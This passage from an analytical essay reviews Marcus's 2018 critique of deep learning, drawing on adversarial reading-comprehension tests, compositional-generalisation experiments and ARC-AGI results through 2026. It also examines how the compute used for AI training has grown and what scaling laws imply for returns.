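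Jia and Liang added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. A program took the question, swapped its names and numbers for similar ones, and replaced adjectives and other nouns with their opposites, so that "domestic" became "foreign". It then turned the altered question into a statement containing a false answer of the same type as the correct one. Paid online workers corrected the grammar. The added sentence looked relevant but did not change the correct answer.

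For example, one paragraph about Super Bowl 50 mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. A network called BiDAF correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." This sentence is about a different game and doesn't give anyone's age, but BiDAF changed its answer to "Jeff Dean". It had apparently been picking a name near words like those in the question.

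Across sixteen published systems, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The test was somewhat harsh, because it tried up to five added sentences on each system and kept the most damaging one. With a single sentence chosen at random, the average was about 47. People's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 on the same random sentences. There is little doubt that the added sentences caused the systems' errors, because in 96.6% of the cases where one of the four main systems went wrong, it had taken its answer from the added sentence.

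The retraining experiment is the best support for Marcus's argument about interpolation. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with distracting sentences included, and its score on the altered paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the extra sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false names, the score fell back to 39.2, because BiDAF had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the false names used in training, such as Jeff Dean.

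### Known commands in new combinations

The third experiment directly addressed Marcus's point about rules. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, at Facebook's AI laboratory, invented a language of about 20,000 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "walk and run" means WALK RUN. They trained recurrent networks, the standard design for language before the transformer, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

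When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random into training and test sets, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. They then trained networks on commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that needed more, and the best result was about 21%. In a further test, the training data included "jump" only by itself, but included combinations such as "walk twice" and "run twice" for every other verb. The networks got about 1% of "jump twice" and similar combinations right.

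A child who can jump and knows what "twice" means can jump twice without being taught. But when the researchers held back "turn left" instead of "jump", the networks scored about 90%, because the action of turning left also occurred in many other commands. The networks could combine a familiar action with new words if the action had appeared in enough settings. This suggests that a network with much more varied training might do better, and that the failure may not be due to a missing mechanism for rules.

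### The replies, and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

Deep-learning researchers answered Marcus mostly on Twitter. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, called his article disappointing. He objected, fairly, that it barely addressed successes such as machine translation, and he argued that networks learn internal representations of a sentence as well as a mapping from input to output.

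A more useful disagreement was about how to remedy deep learning's limits. Yann LeCun of Facebook and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning, both hoped for progress from unsupervised learning, in which a network trains on unlabelled data. Marcus saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". He preferred to use networks as "one tool among many", combining their strength in perception with symbolic systems, which are good at inference and abstraction. Symbolic AI, the older tradition, works with explicit rules and variables, as a computer program does.

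People within the field also had doubts. Hinton had told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the method he had helped popularize for calculating weight changes. François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote a leading software library for neural networks, thought work on vision and speech had reached diminishing returns.

The strongest opposing argument came in March 2019 from Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson". In chess, he noted, researchers who built human knowledge into their programs lost to a machine that searched enormous numbers of positions. The same happened later in Go, once programs combined search with self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned edge detectors outperformed hand-designed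 ones. Each time, Sutton wrote, the built-in knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researchers who supplied it, but it stopped improving results, while computing kept getting cheaper. He concluded that researchers should rely on search and learning, the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

Sutton defended the field's bias against prior knowledge, which Marcus had called a defect. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied to Sutton within days that people still contributed to the design. The networks that succeeded in vision use convolution, in which one detector slides across the whole image, and a person had built in that idea. Sutton had also chosen his cases with hindsight. His lesson is clearest for knowledge of a particular subject, such as the value of a rook in chess. The variables and rules that Marcus wanted are about as general as learning itself, so one could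 accept all of Sutton's history and still think Marcus was right.

For some time the evidence seemed to support the sceptics. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) reported that distracting sentences still fooled most of the systems that did well on SQuAD. In *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, Tsimenidis (2020) reviewed Marcus's list nearly three years on and found the limits "neither unimportant nor diminishing over time". He thought networks would never extrapolate. He wrote this seven months after GPT-3 appeared but does not discuss it.

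### How later networks passed the old tests

Progress came through unsupervised learning on an enormous scale, an approach Marcus had discounted. One of the challenges he proposed in 2018 was a school science exam for thirteen-year-olds. In September 2019 Aristo, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions of such an exam, excluding those with diagrams. Most of its improvement came from pretrained language models like BERT.

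Marcus had also used invented words to show what networks could not do. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 immediately knows who has one. In 2020, OpenAI gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words, and it used the words correctly in sentences. This answers half of his first concern, about how much data deep learning needs. GPT-3 needed only one definition for each word, but it had first been trained on about 300 billion tokens of text, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime.

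Researchers have since found two ways to get neural networks to handle Lake and Baroni's commands. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a model related to GPT-3, trained partly on program code, 14 worked examples of how to split a long command into shorter ones and solve these in order. The model then got at least 99% right, even on the longer commands. It got only 16% right when they asked it to reason step by step in the usual way. The model wrote its answers in a compact programming notation, with "three times" as a multiplication, and an ordinary script then wrote the actions out in full.

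Lake and Baroni tried a new kind of training instead of a larger network. In 2023 they trained a small transformer on a long series of small puzzles in which the words kept changing their meanings, so it had to work out each meaning from a few examples and then combine them. It made errors on fewer than 1% of the "jump" commands, but still failed completely on commands longer than any in training. The suspicion raised by "turn left" was partly right, since varied experience did teach a network to combine what it knew.

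All this could still be interpolation, with a training set so large that almost any question falls inside it. That would be consistent with Marcus's theory, since he described adding more varied examples as "trying to broaden the space of training examples". But the theory would then predict little, because being confined to that space may not be a serious limit if it includes most of what people have written. Testing models outside that space requires problems that no training set contains.

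### Chollet's ARC puzzles

In 2019 Chollet designed a test of intelligence, now called ARC-AGI-1. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. By that definition, a high score at chess is weak evidence of intelligence, because a designer can achieve it with enough data. The test consists of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, such as filling every enclosed shape with yellow, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, some puzzles are secret, and solving them requires only very basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

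For years this was the best evidence on Marcus's side. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o, a far larger model, reached only about 5% in 2024 when asked directly, so size alone was achieving very little. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% without a neural network, by searching through combinations of hand-written operations.

Then in December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason in the same way as o1, and the model had seen many of the public puzzles during training. Chollet accepted the result as a real advance. In March 2025 his foundation, ARC Prize, published a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on which the released o3 scored about 3%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no preparation had solved every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, but each puzzle was given to between two and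 ten people, so one person could not necessarily solve them all.

The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the secret puzzles at 20 cents per puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). A year later the top score was 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Entries must run on limited hardware without internet access, so none could consult a leading company's model.

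*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model each write a program meant to turn the first grid into the second and test it on the examples. Another copy then inspects the attempts and revises the answers. Frieder attributes the score to many separate design and training choices rather than to any single one.

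ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is closer to the Breakout experiment. It consists of small games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and the permitted actions, and has to discover what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people need on a first attempt, and 100% means doing at least as well as people on every level. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best official score was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July, the latter by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

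That score came from a model that had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's difficulty to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and condense it when it grew long, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first.

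By September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* was reporting scores with two harnesses. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the provider adapter, preserves its reasoning between moves. With Faisal's figures from December added, the results are:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
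| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

A3C failed when a paddle was a few pixels out of place. GPT-6 Astra worked out entire games it had never seen, and it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is hard to reconcile with the view that networks only learn what to do in particular situations.

### Failures that remain

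Distracting sentences still lowered models' accuracy in October 2024, when Apple researchers added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. One problem, about a boy who picks kiwis over three days, included the remark that five of them were rather small. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by about 65 percentage points for the weakest model and by 17.5 for o1-preview, then OpenAI's best reasoning model.

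Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found something similar in 2025. When they appended irrelevant sentences to math problems, including the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, DeepSeek-R1 gave about three times as many wrong answers. It had made few errors without them, so the effect was much smaller than the one Jia and Liang found. Several generations of models have followed, and they may well do better.

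Another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, drew attention in June 2025. It tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, and found that accuracy fell to zero once there were enough discs. This looks like Lake and Baroni's result for long commands. Critics replied that the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disc, so the full list could exceed the models' output limit, and that some instances of another puzzle in the study had no solution. They added that the same models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs. The paper is decent evidence that the models of 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures by themselves, but weak evidence that they did not understand those procedures.

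The evidence from 2026 is mostly about memory and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra scores almost 30 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 when it has to rely on its own notes. People also manage their own notes on long jobs, and choosing what to write down is a skill that the models have only partly acquired. However, the standard harness may require something people never do, since a person who forgot every thought between moves would also do badly. In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, which limits hardware, the best score was 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize is unclaimed.

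Concern about data has also survived in a changed form. Mithil Vakde, an independent researcher, considers learning from few examples the most important open problem in AI. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that starts from random weights and trains only on about a thousand ARC puzzles, for an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It reaches 44% on the first ARC test and 7% on the second, which is impressive for a method supposed to need millions of examples but still far below what people do. Vakde reasonably leaves systems that practise on "tons of synthetic data" out of the comparison, because a model trained on huge numbers of artificial puzzles may be interpolating on the secret ones, just as BiDAF learned to deal with one kind of distracting sentence.

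### Whether hybrids won

Marcus claims partial vindication. In a July 2025 newsletter essay, he argued that o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had "accidentally" proved the case for hybrids, because they did much better when they could write and run code. He counts code as symbolic AI because it has variables and exact rules. He still held that language models alone fail outside their training, and had presented Apple's Tower of Hanoi results as further proof.

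Some of the ARC results support him. Zeng and colleagues have language models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this method GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games, where its official score had been 13.33%. The public games are not the secret ones, and the researchers reran weak games at a higher setting and kept the better score, but that can hardly account for so large a difference. The idea behind the method is very similar to that of the 2017 Schema Networks.

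*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests the other extreme, a system with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won the contest in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which was better than either part alone, as Case and Danger concluded. But Frieder's agents scored nearly three times as high, and in Frieder's system the language model writes the symbolic part itself.

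The systems of 2026 use symbols, as Marcus said they would have to, but their networks learned to use them. Marcus had expected that people would have to add the machinery for rules, because he thought networks could not acquire it. Kansky and colleagues did add it when they fixed in advance what form a rule could take. In the recent systems, people supply a general tool, such as a programming language, and a network trained on text and code supplies the rules. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra described the games in logical rules and made up its own shorthand for them.

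Sutton would have no reason to object to any of this, because an interpreter contains no knowledge about coloured grids, and writing many programs and keeping those that work is a form of search. The combination was not new either. AlphaZero already joined a network to a hand-written tree search, and Marcus argued in January 2018 that its predecessor was a hybrid for that reason. He was right about what would work if a hybrid is any network with a search or an interpreter attached, though DeepMind, a leading laboratory, was already building such systems when he recommended them. A stricter definition would require rules that people have built into the reasoning itself, and the leading models mostly did not use such rules.

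Marcus's paper described the networks of 2018 accurately, and few of the optimists had evidence as good as Jia and Liang's. Its weak step was to conclude from these failures that "different kinds of solutions" were needed. The networks were small, and each had been trained on one narrow set of examples. In January 2018 nobody yet knew whether a large, broadly trained network would fail in the same way, so the failures did not prove that the methods of the day could not lead to AGI. Marcus's list did not include the ability to come up with new ideas. ARC Prize now plans to test this in early 2027, in its fourth test, with tasks that require more than discovering a hidden rule.

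## Growth in the computing power used for training

Sutton's advice to rely on search and learning assumes that researchers will keep getting more computing power. In 2018 they were getting it very fast. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a short analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that appeared six weeks before the House hearing, put the growth in the largest training runs at more than 300,000-fold since 2012. That is a doubling every 3.4 months, or roughly a factor of ten each year. (Brockman told Congress three and a half months, and others at the time used that figure too.)

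Within a year, two other researchers had interpreted the same numbers differently. Ryan Carey concluded that the growth could not last long, but that AI might pass the computing power of a human brain before it ended. Ben Garfinkel thought the numbers were, if anything, a reason to expect less from AI.

### How OpenAI arrived at 3.4 months

Amodei and Hernandez divided the causes of AI progress into algorithms, data and computing power, and studied computing power because it is the easiest to count. They counted the operations used to train a single model, because they expected this number to track the ability of the best models more closely than chip speed or data centre size would. Their unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

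Laboratories rarely published such a number, so OpenAI had to work it out. AlexNet, the image classifier that Sutskever's team built in 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics processors, each with a top speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second. Processors seldom reach their top speed, and Amodei and Hernandez assumed that these averaged a third of it:

2 × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

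They could also count the arithmetic directly. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiplications, each with an addition, to classify one image. Calculating the weight changes takes about twice as much arithmetic as classifying the image, which triples the total. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times, which by OpenAI's count comes to 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, very close to the other answer.

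Some estimates were much rougher. Google's production translation system had used between ten and a hundred times as much compute as the version in the published paper, so Amodei and Hernandez multiplied the published version's compute by about 32, the geometric mean of ten and a hundred.

OpenAI aimed for estimates that were right within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for a trend this steep. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days to train. That is 18 doublings above AlexNet, while a threefold error is less than two doublings. The choice of models is a bigger weakness. OpenAI picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, and the top of its graph consisted of DeepMind's board-game programs. The compute that one laboratory used on one project therefore made the line for the whole field considerably steeper.

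Better chips explain only a small part of the growth. Until 2014 most researchers trained a network on one to eight processors. By 2016 some used a hundred, and new training methods then made it worthwhile to use far more. OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled only about every two years before 2012. Some of the growth after 2012 probably came from researchers learning to use hardware they had long had access to, a source of growth that would eventually run out.

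OpenAI conceded that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and that physics would limit their efficiency. But the largest training runs still used hardware worth less than $10 million, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. OpenAI concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". Brockman's five-year forecast to Congress went further and assumed only existing hardware technology.

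### What the trend would cost

Carey, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, checked whether anybody could pay for this. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, started from two rates. The largest experiments were growing tenfold in just under a year, while the price of a given amount of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. By his calculation, the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (The exact figures are 1.05 to 1.28 years, because Carey inverted one of the rates, but this hardly affects the result.)

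He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs. Amazon and Google each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development, so he took that as the most a private company could spend on one experiment. Going from $10 million to $20 billion takes 3.3 tenfold increases, which would take about 3.5 to 4.5 years if the trend continued. The American government could keep up with the trend for five to six years if it spent 1% of national income, as it had on the Manhattan Project. Chips a thousand times cheaper than expected would let the trend continue for another three or four years.

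These were upper limits, and Carey pointed out that growth might stop sooner if the research did not pay. He called Brockman's forecast "a bold prediction". Under Carey's own model, companies would drop out before the five years were over.

### The brain as a yardstick

The second half of Carey's argument is more favourable to the optimists. He asked whether the trend would reach amounts of compute that might be enough for AGI before training became too expensive. His main candidate was the compute needed to simulate a human brain from birth to age eighteen.

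The median estimate of the computation needed to simulate a brain for one second was 10¹⁸ operations. Eighteen years at that rate is about 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10²⁶ operations, and training runs would reach that total within three and a half years if the 2018 trend continued. But the 18-year totals ranged from 200 petaflop/s-days, which AlphaGo Zero had already passed, to 7 × 10¹³. These differ by a factor of several hundred billion, so the median is not very informative. The low figure comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the retina with machine-vision programs and scaled up to the whole brain. The high one assumes a simulation of the brain's chemistry.

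Carey also made an error in his support for the median. He said that simulating 100 billion neurons in realistic electrical detail takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, at 1.2 million for each neuron. Those figures multiply to 1.2 × 10¹⁷, about an eighth as much, which would lower the milestone to about 800,000 petaflop/s-days.

Reaching the eighteen-year milestone would produce an adult mind only under strong assumptions. The AI would need a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, similar built-in knowledge and similar data. The programs of 2018 needed far more practice than people to learn. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games before it surpassed the best humans, which would take a person nearly 300 years at an hour a game. Carey therefore added a milestone for running a brain for 300 years, which the trend would reach 14 months after the eighteen-year one. He also considered simulating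 the whole evolution of nervous systems, but that was decades away at any plausible rate of growth.

However, a brain simulation probably wastes a great deal of computing power on biological detail that has nothing to do with thinking. Carey guessed that AGI might come before or after the 300-year mark.

Carey also used a simpler test that does not involve neurons. He asked whether AGI is as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet. He counted the interval between those two systems as six years, though it was about five. Anyone who thinks the remaining gap is larger should expect it to take more than six years. This was a sensible check on people who concluded from the graph that AGI was imminent.

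### Garfinkel's contrary reading

Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, argued that people were interpreting the graph backwards. They already knew what AI had achieved between 2012 and 2018. If they then learned that these achievements had taken 300,000 times more compute, much more than they had supposed, they learned only that each unit of compute had produced less progress than they thought and that the growth in compute was less sustainable. If compute was driving progress, then progress should slow down fairly soon, with AI still disappointingly far from human level.

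Garfinkel considered this the default reading because people apply it in other fields. Drug companies have spent exponentially more on research without finding new drugs any faster, and nobody calls their rising budgets a sign of imminent breakthroughs, so treating AI differently requires a reason.

In a footnote, Garfinkel gave one possible reason to think that faster growth in compute brings AGI closer. This would follow if evidence from outside AI, such as estimates of the brain's computing power, showed how much compute human-level AI needs, if that amount became affordable before the growth stopped, and if having it were nearly enough to build such a system. He thought it very hard to argue convincingly for all of these conditions. In 2019 he was right, since the brain estimates were so far apart and nobody could show that compute was nearly enough.

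Other replies treated an AI system's capability as its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Garfinkel said that if a system of known capability turns out to have used more compute than expected, its algorithms must be less efficient than expected. But people might have misjudged the capability instead, because nobody had a scale running from AlexNet to a human being. By number of cortical neurons, AlphaZero was on a level with a blackbird, and the next few steps up from a blackbird could be much more impressive than the steps leading to it. A critic answered that a real blackbird copes with the open world without millions of practice lives, so the comparison mainly shows how poor the algorithms were.

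Another, narrower reply seems to me the soundest of them only in that it identifies whom the argument applies to.

After seeing OpenAI's graph, anyone who had extrapolated from visible progress without knowing how fast compute was growing should expect AGI later than they did before. The graph is no reason to expect it later if their forecast was already based on compute.

Garfinkel also noted that the graph covered only the best-funded projects, and that the compute available to ordinary researchers might matter more. This turned out to be important because GPT, the ancestor of today's frontier models, took about one petaflop/s-day to train, nearly 2,000 times less than the largest project on the graph.

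### The trend extended to 2026

The rapid growth stopped almost as soon as OpenAI described it. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train in 2020, twice as much as AlphaGo Zero took 31 months earlier. At the rate OpenAI described in 2018, the largest training run would by then have used more than 500 times as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero's.

In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend line to the training compute of 93 models from the previous decade and got a doubling time of 5.7 months. They also repeated OpenAI's analysis for 2012 to 2017 with more models and got 3.7 months, so OpenAI had not miscalculated. They preferred to separate ordinary models from a group trained with unusually large amounts of compute, which began with DeepMind's first AlphaGo in late 2015. Compute in this large-scale group doubled only about every ten or eleven months.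 OpenAI's trend line was too steep because it started among the ordinary models and ended among the large-scale ones.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute that Sevilla directs, gives a growth rate of five times a year for frontier language models since 2020. That is a doubling every 5.2 months. It sounds close to the 2018 rate, but small differences in doubling time add up. AlphaGo Zero dates from October 2017, and December 2026 is 110 months later, so the 2018 trend gives

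1,860 × 2^(110/3.4) ≈ 10¹³ petaflop/s-days

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists as known is that of xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The comparison looks like this:

| | Petaflop/s-days | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 0.006 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 1,860 | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4, 2023 | about 240,000 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4, 2025 | about 6 million | 5 × 10²⁶ |
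| Carey's median for a brain running 18 years | about 7 million | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2018 trend extended to December 2026 | about 10 trillion | 9 × 10³² |

Carey was right that the trend had to end. Extending it gives a training run nearly two million times larger than the largest known one. Even if the price of computing had fallen at the faster of Carey's two rates, that run would cost about $280 trillion, more than twice what the world economy produces in a year.

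The figures for recent models are uncertain because companies no longer publish them. Epoch AI labels its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on the evidence. Outside guesses for the largest models of 2026 go up to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. This uncertainty does not affect the comparison with the 2018 trend.

Brockman's five-year forecast, which ran to June 2023, was badly wrong for the largest training runs. A doubling every three and a half months would have produced a run some 700,000 times the size of AlphaGo Zero's by then, but GPT-4, released that March, was only about 130 times the size. From GPT to GPT-4, however, compute grew about 240,000-fold in 57 months, which is a doubling every 3.2 months. Compute for language models therefore grew at about the pace Brockman had described for almost the whole period, because it started so far below that of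 the largest runs. He had not forecast this catch-up, and nobody could repeat it from GPT-4's level.

Grok 4's training compute is about equal to Carey's brain figure, given how rough both numbers are. The model arrived seven years after he wrote, twice as long as the trend implied. With Carey's error corrected, AI passed the mark earlier, around the beginning of 2025. Reaching it did not produce an adult human mind, but Carey had never said that compute alone would. His simpler test held up, since six years passed without AGI. Still, the models near this milestone are far more general than any from 2018. Brain comparisons indicated where AI would become broadly useful better than one would expect from such poor estimates, though this may be luck.

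### What a tenfold rise in compute buys

Garfinkel's other claim was about returns, and in 2018 nobody had measured them well. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did so for language models. They measured each model's loss, which is the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. They found that if one spends the compute C sensibly, the loss L falls along a smooth curve,

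L ≈ (C₀/C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so it falls by 11%. Such formulas are called scaling laws. This one gave companies a reason to pay for larger runs, because they could now estimate the result before they spent the money.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of the extra compute to enlarge the network. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that this was a mistake, and that the network and its training text should grow at the same rate. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and trained on over four times as much text, for about the same compute. It did better on nearly every test. Their formula was

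L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the compute is about 6ND. The 1.69 stands for the part of text that no model can predict, such as which name a novelist will pick for a character.

Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of 1.94. Ten times the compute allows about 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as much text, and the loss falls to 1.86. This seemingly tiny drop removes almost 30% of the error that a model could remove. Another tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller gain, lowering the loss to 1.81. In this sense, Garfinkel was right to expect low returns on compute.

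However, a model's loss does not measure what it can do. A slightly better predictor may be able to follow an argument that the previous model could not, and nobody has a formula for when that happens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Scaling laws justified confidence that larger models would predict text better, but in 2020 they were not enough to predict that such models would write software.

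OpenAI's more recent figures show that models can become much more capable while their loss barely falls. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that laboratories use such figures to set shared safety limits. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz noted that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. The models became much more capable in that time anyway, mostly through reinforcement learning.

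The recent acceleration is less certain than the long flat stretch. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own program code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape comes from the measurement method. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, responded with Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

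### Doing more with the same compute

The 2018 graph also leaves out improvements in efficiency. In 2020 Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI showed that researchers could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute than in 2012. The gains seem to be faster for language models. Epoch AI finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. It also warns that the estimates rest on dubious statistical assumptions, and that changing these can shift some results by nearly a factor of ten.

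The usual name for these gains, "algorithmic progress", may be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have probably raised computing efficiency less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year. This is compatible with Epoch AI's much larger number if most of the gains come from better training data, as Epoch AI suspects. In that case, the learning methods of 2018 were closer to sufficient than the overall gains suggest, and better data made them much more productive.

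Raw compute doubled about every eight months from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4. If efficiency also tripled every year, the two combined would double about every four months, close to the rate in OpenAI's graph. If efficiency rose only 30% a year, the doubling time would be a little over six months. These figures are only a rough guide, because a Go program and a language model have no common measure of efficiency, and the 2018 trend did not include efficiency either.

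The best evidence for large savings is from December 2026. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶. Anthropic was therefore making better models than Grok-3 with no more compute, and often with less. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more than 10²⁶.

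Garfinkel's prediction was therefore half right. Growth in the largest training runs slowed sooner than he had reason to expect, but the results were not disappointing. He had inferred low returns from image classifiers and game-playing programs. Language models, better data and training in reasoning then changed how much capability a unit of compute could produce. His argument was sound as a warning against predicting AGI from a graph of spending, but weaker as a forecast, because it assumed that the returns of 2012 to 2018 would carry over to different kinds of systems.

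### Money, power and chips in 2026

No company came near Carey's ceiling of $20 billion for one training run. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates and puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, which would have made the increase since GPT-4 considerably larger than tenfold. Part of the gap may arise because the dashboard's trend covers a group of leading models, while Poleg's chart covers only the record holder. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, a rate that gives a tenfold improvement in just under six years, well within the range Carey assumed.

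Money was available when the 2018 trend ended, but for several years after AlphaGo Zero few people saw a good reason to spend more of it on a single run. Scaling laws later gave them a reason, though a larger run was still not always better value. Each GPT release up to GPT-4 had been about a hundred times the size of its predecessor. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, reports that OpenAI broke this pattern with GPT-5, which would have needed 10²⁷ operations to continue it. The very large GPT-4.5 had disappointed users a few months earlier.

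Companies spend heavily on computing, but the money goes to serving customers and smaller experiments as well as large training runs. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. The 2026 figure is an annual rate of almost $40 billion, twice what Carey thought a company could put into one experiment, and the spending has been growing fourfold a year. Two more years of that growth would bring it to over $600 billion, three times his ceiling for the American government.

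The hardware for much larger training runs already exists. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If its chips averaged a third of their top speed, the same fraction OpenAI assumed for AlexNet's chips, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about twelve days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027.

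Power supply and construction time determine how quickly computing power can grow beyond that. The largest sites draw close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and take around two years to build, so data centres for 2028 have to be under way now. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That is about two and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2, whereas training compute has been growing fivefold every year.

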